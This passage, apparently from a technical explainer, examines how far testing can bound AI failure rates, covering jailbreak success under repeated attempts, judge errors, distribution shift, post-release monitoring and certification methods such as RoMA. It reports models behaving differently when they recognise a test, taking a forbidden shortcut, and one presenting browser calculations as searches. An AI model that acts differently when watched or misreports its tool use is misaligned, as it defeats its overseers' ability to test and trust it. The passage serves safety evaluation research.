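The ranking of attackers also changed with the number of attempts per request. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attacker did better with a single attempt, but another had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the first attacker's success rate was 75% and the second's was 93%. Testing with only one attempt per request would have wrongly made the first attacker look more dangerous.

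The forecast depends on attempts being independent, but a human attacker learns from each refusal and may succeed sooner than predicted. The forecast could also be too high, because under a beta distribution every request succeeds eventually. If a safeguard blocks some requests completely, the true success rate levels off below 100%.

### Comparing attack success rates

Two systems can have the same true rate and different measured ones because of the judge. If α is the true attack success rate, the expected measured rate is

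(share of harmful answers the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it flags) × (1 − α)

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, α is 50% for both systems and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Such differences occur in practice. Another research group found that its judges often labeled Claude 2.1's answers as harmful when it declined a request in one particular way, but rarely made this error with other models.

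The requests used in a test may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that an earlier study had classed as forbidden political activity under OpenAI's policy. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a system is unsafe. The researchers recommend defining the attacker, the goals and the criteria for success before testing, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and type of attack.

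### Guarantees against a defined attack

Once testers have defined an attack precisely, they can put an upper confidence bound on its success rate. *PROSAC* (Liu, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) does this for image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Each trial is one image, which the attacker may alter by a limited amount. The system fails if it labels the original correctly and the altered version wrongly.

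Most attacks have settings that the attacker can adjust, and the guarantee covers all the settings in a stated range. The procedure has three steps:

1. Attack 1,000 randomly chosen images with one setting and count the failures.
2. Calculate a p-value, which limits the probability of seeing so few failures if the true rate were above 10%.
3. Repeat this for the other settings, keep the highest p-value, and certify the model if it is at most 5%.

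A model can fail on roughly 80 of 1,000 images at the worst setting and still pass. Testing many settings doesn't require a stricter threshold, as running many tests normally would, because the model has to pass at every setting and one lucky result isn't enough. If its failure rate is above 10% at any setting, it has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing overall. When there are too many settings to try, the researchers use a search program to look for the worst one. The formal guarantee then requires a stricter threshold, because the search may miss the worst setting.

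The guarantee applies only to the named attack and the stated limit on how much it may alter an image. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, passed at a limit of 0.16 on the paper's scale and failed at 0.17 when the attacker could not see inside the model. It failed at 0.026 against a stronger attack that uses the model's internal workings. Someone who knew only about the weaker attack would have had a correct certificate for alterations six times as large as those that made the model fail under the stronger one. An attack nobody has invented yet could be stronger still, and testing more images would not reveal it.

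*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds for any set of adversarial actions, including actions the model was not trained to resist, but the analyst has to choose the set. For images, the analyst can at least define the set clearly as every change up to a certain size. Language models have no obvious equivalent, because an attacker can rewrite a prompt completely and still ask for the same thing.

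### Is the worst case the only one that matters?

One argument for concentrating on adversarial testing is that intelligent attackers don't choose their prompts at random. A prompt that makes the system fail adds almost nothing to the failure rate if ordinary users would send it once in 100 million messages, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and publish it for others. A low failure rate in ordinary use therefore gives little protection against someone who wants the system to fail. The results of Feng and colleagues show how much attackers can achieve through persistence alone.

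The opposing argument is that a search for dramatic failures finds some that hardly ever happen and overlooks common ones. In the AuditBench experiments, for example, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent the results of a tool that runs ready-made scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. The agent identified a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 when it had only ordinary chat. The same tool more than doubled the agent's success at identifying a tendency to defer to users, so the scenarios helped with some behaviours and distracted from others.

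Existing test sets also concentrate on dangers that researchers already know about. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only predefined risks. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The harmful requests were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show whether the requests resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow that comparison.

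Which argument is stronger depends on whether anyone is trying to cause the failure. People who ask a medical chatbot about a dose don't want it to recommend a fatal one. If it did so in one in a million of the estimated 125 million daily health messages, 125 people a day would be at risk without any attacker. Random sampling of real questions is the right test for that failure, which a red team trying to extract forbidden information might never find. For instructions on making a weapon, a determined attacker's success rate matters far more than the rate across ordinary messages.

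A red team measures only what its own members can do. A more skilled attacker could succeed more often, so the team's success rate is a lower limit on the worst case. Treating it as an upper limit requires evidence that real attackers will not be more capable, better informed or more persistent than the testers.

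## When does a bound from testing fail to hold in deployment?

Ordinary users, as well as attackers, send a system inputs that its testers never tried. The failure rate these users experience can therefore be far higher than a bound that was correct for the test.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in answer to every Swahili question and never in any other language. One test prompt in 100,000 is in Swahili, so a test of 520 prompts will almost certainly contain none, and the developer can report an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. If a chain of Kenyan clinics then adopts the chatbot and nine in ten of the clinics' questions are in Swahili, it will fail 90% of the time. A larger test would not have helped, because with ten million prompts the developer would have seen about 100 failures and correctly put the failure rate on test prompts near 0.001%. Kaur makes the general argument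 that all the failures may lie in kinds of input that are very rare in the test but make up nearly all of deployment.

### Two assumptions that link a test to real use

One possible link is a cap on how much more common any input is in deployment than in the test. Let T(x) and D(x) be the probabilities of input x in the test and in deployment, and f(x) the chance that the system fails on it. If D(x) is never more than w times T(x), then

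p<sub>deployment</sub> = Σ<sub>x</sub> D(x) f(x) ≤ w Σ<sub>x</sub> T(x) f(x) = w × p<sub>test</sub>

The deployment bound is therefore w times the test bound. With w = 10, a bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%, and the developer would need about 5,200 prompts without a failure, instead of 520, to get back to 0.57%. This worst case assumes that every failure occurs on inputs that are ten times as common in deployment as in testing. In the Swahili example, w is 90,000, which makes the bound useless.

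No finite w exists if deployment contains inputs that the test could never have produced. Developers can then assume that a share u of deployment inputs is unfamiliar and that the rest follow the test distribution. If the system might fail on every unfamiliar input, and b is the bound from the test, the bound for deployment is

(1 − u) × b + u

| Clean prompts | Bound on the test distribution | Deployment bound if w = 10 | Deployment bound if u = 1% |
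|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.03% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 1.0003% |

More testing can compensate for a fixed w but not for a fixed u. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the bound can't fall below 1%. A developer could lower that minimum by making the system decline unfamiliar inputs, or by finding a reason to believe that the system fails on only some of them.

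The value of u also needs evidence. If a developer reads 1,000 messages to an earlier version and finds that the test covers all of them, u could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three. If b and u are each 95% bounds, confidence in the combined bound is only guaranteed to be at least 90%, because either could be too low.

Kaur's comparison of harmful test requests with real queries also shows how hard it is to justify any link. The requests came from the AdvBench and HarmBench sets, which differed from each other about as much as they differed from the queries, so using both does not make a test more like ordinary traffic. But similarity scores can't be converted into a value of w or u.

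### Forecasting from real conversations

Testing on the traffic itself is more direct. In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to do this before a model's release, called deployment simulation (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers take conversations that users had with the previous model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader model checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour. Each reply counts as one trial, and the share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.

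OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5, and reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at what had happened in real use, although the model was already public. The forecasts for the earlier versions were retrospective.

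The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The researchers forecast that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, the model would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. If the forecast had come from 300,000 replies, it would have been based on about five failures, and the exact 95% upper bound would have been 3.5 per 100,000. The actual rate was ten times that bound, because the bound would have accounted only for chance in which replies were sampled. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between their simulated environment and the real one.

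They separated this cause from changes in what users ask by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. They estimate that, with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So changes in users' messages between versions mattered fairly little for these behaviours in these months.

According to the paper's figures, the forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Multiplying every forecast by four would have made them high enough for all but the calculator trick. A developer could use such a factor as an empirical substitute for w, but 20 results from one release are weak evidence about the next release.

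The method's usefulness also depends on what it is compared with. Among types of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least half between versions, simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor worked about as well as simulation overall. Simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 types, though its average score was slightly worse.

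Outside researchers cannot access these conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, which date from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a surprisingly small increase for such old data. But WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may represent another company's users less well.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Measuring those requires applying the techniques for rare events to real conversations. Agents are also difficult to test because a replayed agent needs files and websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm being studied. The researchers instead had a language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When they gave the imitating model the original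 code and records of earlier tool use, another model could no longer tell simulated runs from real ones better than chance.

### What if the judge is wrong?

All these rates count what a judge flags. To allow for missed failures, testers have to divide the bound by the share of failures that the judge catches, so the bound doubles if the judge misses half of them.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured that share for four automated judges on 596 answers that people had labelled. The last column shows each result applied to a test of 520 answers in which the judge flags nothing.

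| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Corrected 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for the task | 97.4% | 0.59% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 0.89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 9.7% |

The last three are small general-purpose models given a short instruction that Gao did not tune, so larger models with better instructions may do much better. The table still shows why a bound means little without a record of the judge's accuracy.

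False alarms cause the opposite problem, and they matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.001% and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers. A million answers then contain ten real failures and about 1,000 false alarms. If the judge catches all ten failures, it flags 0.101% of answers, compared with 0.100% if the system never failed.

People can remove the false alarms by reading the 1,010 flagged answers. The missed failures are harder to find because they are among the 999,000 answers that nobody has read. If experts read 3,000 of these and find no failures, the rate of missed failures could still be 0.1%, which is 100 times the true failure rate in this example.

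Judges also do worse on some kinds of material than on others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful after attacks on four models. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper prints 78%, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.) On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than guessing. These cases were difficult by design, since one judge had already flagged every answer, and the study can't show how many failures judges miss.

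On less selected material, an automated judge can reach nearly the same total as people while making many errors that cancel out. Of 300 answers in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people classed 136 as unsafe and GPT-4o classed 150 as unsafe. Using a newer judge does not remove the uncertainty. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recently released judges differed by about 30% in the attack success rates they gave for the same two models.

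### Correcting a bound for the judge's errors

Testers can allow for an imperfect judge if they know its error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the acceptable failure rate δ into a limit on the share of answers that the judge flags. The formula is the earlier one for measured attack success rates, with δ in place of α. If δ is 5% and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, the limit is 0.9 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.25%.

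The two error rates are estimates from a small set of answers labelled by people, so the test needs a margin. Suppose that set has 100 harmful and 900 harmless answers, and the judge then rates 10,000 new ones. By the paper's formula, the system passes at 95% confidence only if the judge flags less than 8.0% of the new answers, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 3.5%. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate accounts for about four fifths of the variance behind the margin, so labelling more harmless answers would shrink the margin more than running the judge on more new ones.

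The researchers prove that this test approves more safe systems than one that uses only the human labels, provided the judge is good enough; with a poor judge, it approves fewer. Their main illustration has a tolerance of 25%, but the correction becomes impractical for rare failures. If δ is 0.001% and the judge's false-alarm rate is 0.1%, people would have to label more than 30 million harmless answers before even a flawless system had a 50% chance of passing. At such rates, having people check every flagged answer takes far less work.

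The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled answers as on the new ones. Given how much the judge's accuracy varied in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, developers would need fresh labels for each new model and each new type of input.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a bound fail in deployment even when the questions are identical to those in the test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test prompts and never fails on those. If it passes 520 prompts without a failure, only 52 of them show how it behaves in real use, and the bound rises from 0.57% to 5.6%. If the model recognises every test, u in the earlier formula is close to 100%, and more samples only show how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

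Developers report that models increasingly recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity during automated audits and had a judge score each transcript. The judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) finds a similar gap in Google's safety report on its newest model. He writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that awareness is much higher than before and that its effect is unclear.

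A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The experiment covers one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

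Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

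The models' written reasoning offers an explanation. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, and they often guessed the purpose wrongly. They succeeded in 61% of the runs where they correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, but in only 23% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. The test and real cases were only roughly matched, but a developer still can't correct for awareness of being tested by simply adding a safety margin, because the size and direction of the error depend on what the model thinks the tester wants.

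*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

### Can testers stop a model from noticing?

Test designers can respond by making tests more realistic, but they have to do so again for each generation of models. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), larger models rely less on the format of a prompt and more on its context, so removing exam-style wording helps less than it used to. OpenAI warns, in Infobae's account, that a setting which seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Some cues can't be removed, because a model has good reason to suspect a test when it is given work that it knows nobody yet gives to AI models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*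 (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes work of this kind.

Replaying real conversations avoids most of the cues. Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 calls it a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | almost 100% |
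| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight in general | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

(Scheming means covertly working against the developer's aims.) This is the strongest evidence for any of the replies, because a bound depends on the model being equally suspicious in testing and deployment, and here it nearly was. But the conversations contain only situations that users have already created, so a developer can't replay them to learn whether a model would sabotage a power station.

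Testers can also look inside the model for awareness of being tested and try to suppress it. This matters because models don't always voice that awareness, which Anthropic found to be significant in its Mythos 5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company weakened the internal signals associated with recognising a test. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results hardly changed. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look safer than it is. Anthropic also offers another explanation, that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would protect real users too.

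Suppression of evaluation awareness is also incomplete. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to produce a marker when a prompt looks like a test. Adding a sentence stating that the prompt was not a test brought the marker close to zero and worked better than altering the model's internal activity. Suppression may be easier in a model built to react to tests than in one that learned to do so on its own.

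Discarding every run in which a model shows awareness of being tested would leave mostly harmless-looking runs, because models are more likely to suspect a test when the request is dangerous. Training a model not to misbehave doesn't fully solve the problem either. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that when OpenAI trained models against scheming, covert behaviour became rarer but the models became more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may exist only in tests.

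### How long does a bound last?

A bound that holds on the day of release applies only to that model, with the tools and users it has then. In production data from Williams and colleagues, GPT-5 produced hateful content in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.1 in 38.0, GPT-5.2 in 17.8 and GPT-5.4 in 39.0. A bound of 15 per 100,000 would have been correct for GPT-5 but too low for all three later models.

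New tools create new ways to fail. A chatbot without a browser can't pass off a calculation as a web search, so tests of it could not have counted that failure. Failure rates also change while the version stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within one version's period of use than between one version and the next. They caution that OpenAI changed the system prompt and other settings during those periods, but such changes are also what makes a bound from testing stop holding.

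Monitoring after release can replace a bound that no longer holds with a new one. Each week, the developer draws a random sample of real conversations, has a judge check them for failures and recalculates the bound. Because the sample comes from deployment, the developer no longer has to assume that test results apply to real use, only that next week's use will resemble this week's.

To support a bound of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the developer needs to sample about 30,000 replies every week and find no failures. Over a year, up to 5% of the 52 weekly bounds could be too low, and there could be as much as a 93% chance that at least one is. Raising the weekly confidence to 99.9% lowers that maximum chance to about 5% but increases the weekly sample to about 69,000 replies. Combining several weeks of samples would require fewer replies per week, but the bound would apply to an average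 failure rate that includes older versions.

Monitoring limits how long a failure lasts but does not prevent it. Suppose an update raises the rate of dangerous medical answers to one in 1,000. A developer who checks 30,000 health answers a week, or about 4,300 a day, has a 99% chance of sampling at least one dangerous answer on the first day. At the 125 million health messages a day estimated earlier, the system would give about 125,000 dangerous answers that day. Releasing the update to 1% of users first would reduce that to about 1,250.

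The judge's errors remain, and unfamiliar inputs are still a problem if the developer can't read all the traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, traffic through OpenAI's API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to the use of their data. If such traffic makes up 20% of the total and nothing else is known about it, u is 20%, and the bound for all users can't fall below 20% however closely the developer monitors the rest.

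## Can a failure-rate bound serve as a certificate?

Monitoring can begin only once people are using a system. A regulator who has to approve or reject a system before release needs a rule for deciding from test results. Levy and Perl (2026) make the most explicit proposal for such a rule in *Bounding the Black Box*. They complain that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require developers of high-risk systems to show that the risk is acceptable, but don't give a number for "acceptable" or a way to check it.

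### A limit first, then a test

In their procedure, a public authority first sets the acceptable failure rate δ and the input domain, which is the range of variation the system must handle, such as sensor noise or different wordings of a request. A tester then samples from that domain and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is at most δ.

Working in this order prevents a developer from picking a convenient tolerance after seeing the results. Anyone with access to the system can repeat the test against the same δ and domain, and a failed repeat would invalidate the certificate. Testers need only the system's outputs and confidence scores, so an outside body could rerun the test after every substantial update. These advantages don't depend on how the tester calculates the bound, which is where the proposal has problems.

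### How RoMA and gRoMA work

The calculation uses two existing programs. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, wrote the first for image classifiers, which give every possible label a confidence score. It estimates how often random disturbances, such as scratches on a camera lens, would make the classifier mislabel one particular image:

1. Make about 1,000 copies of the image, each randomly altered by no more than a set amount.
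2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, using a standard test (Anderson–Darling). If they don't, stretch or compress the scale with a formula called the Box–Cox transformation and check again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
4. From the average and spread of the scores, calculate how often a score should exceed a cut-off, such as 60%. This is the estimated failure rate for the image.

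In one example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 altered copies of an image. The wrong-label scores averaged 49.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. The 60% cut-off was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and about 4% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. With failures this common, the testers could have counted the copies above the cut-off instead. The bell curve is useful when failures are too rare to appear among the copies, because it gives a probability for scores higher than any observed.

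Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extended the method from one image to a whole category, such as airplanes. Their program draws a sample of images from the category, drops those that the classifier gets wrong, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the results. It then adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true average. The inequality works for any distribution, provided that no value can lie outside known limits. For values between 0 and 1 and n images, the margin is

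t = √[ln(1/α) / (2n)]

where 1 − α is the confidence level. With 100 images and 99% confidence, the margin is 15 percentage points.

The gRoMA experiment used 100 images per category and a margin of 5 points. The estimated robustness of the ten categories ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%, and the reported chance of an error above 5 points is at most 0.16% for any category. If scores can range from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows only that the chance of such an error in one direction is at most 61%. Levy and colleagues got the smaller figure by using narrower limits, five standard deviations either side of the observed scores. But an image of an unusual airplane that the classifier nearly always mislabels after a small disturbance would fall outside those limits, and a sample of 100 could easily miss it. Even if one accepts the narrower limits, the 5-point margin puts the upper bound on the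 failure rate above 5%.

### How many images would a certificate take?

Levy and Perl apply the procedure to a car's automatic emergency brake, with a δ of one in a billion borrowed from aviation. They point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples 99% confidence requires, but they don't give the answer. Since the bound is the estimated failure rate plus the margin, the margin can be at most δ, even if the estimate is zero. Solving for n gives

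n = ln(1/α) / (2δ<sup>2</sup>)

The table compares this with the exact test from the rule of three, in which every trial counts as a success or a failure. Both columns use 99% confidence.

| Acceptable failure rate (δ) | Trials in an exact test with no failures | Images with a Hoeffding margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
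| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

At a million images a second, the exact test in the last row would take 77 minutes and the Hoeffding test about 73,000 years. RoMA would also have to run the classifier on about 1,000 copies of each image. The margin is so large because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable data possible, in which half the values are 0 and half are 1. When nearly every value is close to 0, the margin is much larger than it needs to be.

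Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is "notoriously conservative" and worry that developers might have to abandon systems that are safe enough. This part of the proposal is easy to fix. A tester could alter each image once, record whether the classifier gets it wrong, and use the exact bound. The correct label is already known, so the test needs no fallible judge. For a δ of one in 1,000, the tester would need only about 4,600 independent images. For one in a billion, the tester would still have to find or generate 4.6 billion, and the bell curve was used to avoid samples that large.

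### Does the bell curve hold in the tail?

The scores often don't follow a bell curve. When Levy and Katz ran RoMA on 10,000 test images, only 1,282 had bell-shaped scores before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA produced a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. If testers leave the remaining images out of the average, the certificate covers only the images on which the method worked.

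The estimate can also be wrong for images that pass the check, because the check mainly compares the curve with scores that testers have observed. A failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a cut-off six standard deviations above the average, but the highest of 1,000 scores is typically only about 3.2 standard deviations above it. Suppose one alteration in 100,000, perhaps a particular pattern of glare, makes the classifier miss a pedestrian completely. A test with 1,000 copies has a 99% chance of containing no such alteration. If the other scores follow a bell curve, RoMA can then report a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is 10,000 times higher.

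RoMA's estimate may barely change even when the sample includes a failure. Suppose the wrong-label scores average 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one copy out of 1,000 scores 70%. That copy is a real failure, so the exact 99% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.7%. RoMA uses only the average and the spread, which a single score hardly changes, so its estimate would rise from one in a billion to about three in a billion. The check for a bell curve might miss the outlier.

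Levy and Perl warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so lead to "falsely certifying an unsafe system". Their main evidence that the method is accurate comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which tested it on small artificial networks. For each network, a program divided up the whole input space to find the exact share of inputs on which the network fails. On the six networks for which the program finished, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact share.

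However, those six networks failed on between 11% and 95% of inputs. An error of one percentage point hardly matters at such rates, but it is ten million times a δ of one in a billion. RoMA underestimated the failure rate for four of the six. Levy and Perl mention aircraft collision-avoidance networks as an example of networks small enough to check exactly, but the exact program ran out of time on all five in the comparison. Nobody could therefore check RoMA's estimates that these networks failed on 0.8% to 2.8% of inputs.

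The same comparison paper tried the method on two language models, both versions of BERT with 110 million parameters that label a sentence as positive or negative, but not on chatbots. When the researchers replaced words with similar ones, the scores were bell-shaped for 82% of sentences with one model and 75% with the other. When they imitated typing errors by changing single characters, the scores were not bell-shaped even after the transformation. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of an exhaustive count, but the true failure rates were again high, at 5% to 6%.

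Levy and Perl accept that no formal certificate is possible in such a case. They suggest either checking every input in a limited domain, which quickly becomes impractical, or switching to a nearby domain where the scores do follow the curve, for example from typing errors to word substitutions. The tester would have to state in the certificate which inputs it leaves out. That is honest, but the tester would be choosing what to certify based on where the statistics are convenient, and the certificate would not cover the typing errors that users will still make.

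A more basic difficulty is that RoMA records the highest confidence in a wrong label, so it needs a fixed set of labels, and a medical chatbot's free-text answers have none. If a tester first had another model sort the answers into "safe" and "unsafe", the test would also measure that model's confidence. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* (2026) identifies a related problem. Learned evaluators can make data dependent in ways that break a certificate's assumptions, so a system can look certified while still violating its safety limits.

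### The braking example

Levy and Perl describe the emergency-brake case as a "structured proof-of-concept". They conclude that the procedure produces a concrete, auditable certificate for such a system, but they report no images, failure counts or bounds. They say full validation would require a real deployed system, an independently set δ and repeated certification across software updates.

Even as a plan, the example is incomplete, because its limit is one failure in a billion hours of operation, while each trial in gRoMA is one altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If every image showed a pedestrian and the network misread one image in a billion, it would misread about one every 9,000 hours. Most single misread images would do no harm, because the next image arrives a thirtieth of a second later. To estimate the accident rate from the image error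 rate, engineers would need to know how many images in a row the network must misread for the car to brake too late, and how strongly those errors depend on one another.

The test also starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so a pedestrian it misses in an undisturbed picture never enters the sample. In the gRoMA experiment, the classifier misclassified about 6.3% of its ordinary test images, and the robustness scores did not include those errors.

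The example also depends on a list. Levy and Perl divide δ among three sources of failure: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. They weight the failure rate under each condition by how often that condition occurs, so the result has the same weakness as the earlier sum over types of driving situation. It has no term for fog, snow or a pedestrian in an unusual costume. It also omits glare through a scratched lens, which may be much worse than either problem alone. The certificate would limit only the risk from the listed disturbances, but the emergency brake would have to work in all conditions.

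Levy and Perl answer that a certificate applies only within its stated domain. They propose a monitor in the car that recognises conditions outside the domain, such as extreme weather, and brings the car to a safe stop. That would help, but the monitor can miss such conditions, so it would need its own failure definition and test. They also suggest that developers whose network fails the certification test should retrain it on its weak points and try again, although repeated attempts weaken the guarantee, as in any such test.

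The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks. Levy and Katz argue that widely used systems in fields such as aerospace are more likely to meet random disturbances than inputs crafted by an attacker. That assumption is reasonable for scratches on a lens, but for a chatbot that must not explain how to make a weapon, it would exclude the people the safeguard is meant to stop.

### How aviation uses one in a billion

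Aviation applies the figure of one in a billion to each failure condition separately, so it is not a precedent for certifying a system by its overall failure rate. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, the figure comes from an overall objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each condition is allotted a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion hours. The figure therefore depends on a rough guess about how long the list of such conditions is.

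Engineers design an aircraft to meet this target. They combine parts whose failure rates they can measure, as in the earlier example of the backup generators, and calculate how often a dangerous combination of failures would occur. They rely on this calculation because nobody flies an aircraft for billions of hours before approving it. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, covers how to calculate the average probability of a failure condition per flight hour.

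A low calculated failure rate is not enough, either. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an earlier version of the guidance, designers should assume that any single component can fail during any flight, however improbable the failure, and the aircraft must still be able to continue and land safely. By that standard, a braking network could not be the only safeguard against a fatal crash, even if it had a flawless one-in-a-billion certificate.

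Regulators treat software differently from generators because it doesn't wear out and has no useful record of random breakdowns. The main software standard, DO-178, governs how engineers develop it and requires them to be able to trace the work through every step. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the checks as mainly code reviews, automated analysis of the code and testing, with more independent checking for more critical software. The aim is to show that the program meets its specification, which engineers can do because they understand how it works. The regulator certifies software only as part of a particular aircraft or engine.

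Testing alone could not have supported aviation's figure of one in a billion, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that one can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Levy and Perl know that aviation relies on inspecting the software, but they argue that nobody can inspect a neural network in the same way, so sampling should replace inspection. But aviation has never relied on sampling to support one in a billion, so its use of that figure is not evidence that sampling can support it.

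Bloomfield and Rushby draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. They think random testing, red teaming and similar checks on a network give "very low confidence", and they recommend adding a simpler safeguard that engineers can verify thoroughly. Suppose a braking network misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, and so does a separate radar system. Testers could support each bound at 99% confidence with about 46,000 trials of that system without a miss. If the two failed independently, both would miss the same pedestrian at most once in 100 million encounters. But heavy rain might affect both, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn against assuming independence. Even so, a bound of one in 10,000 would be useful evidence in such a design, and testers could obtain it.

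### A bound that survives a bad guess

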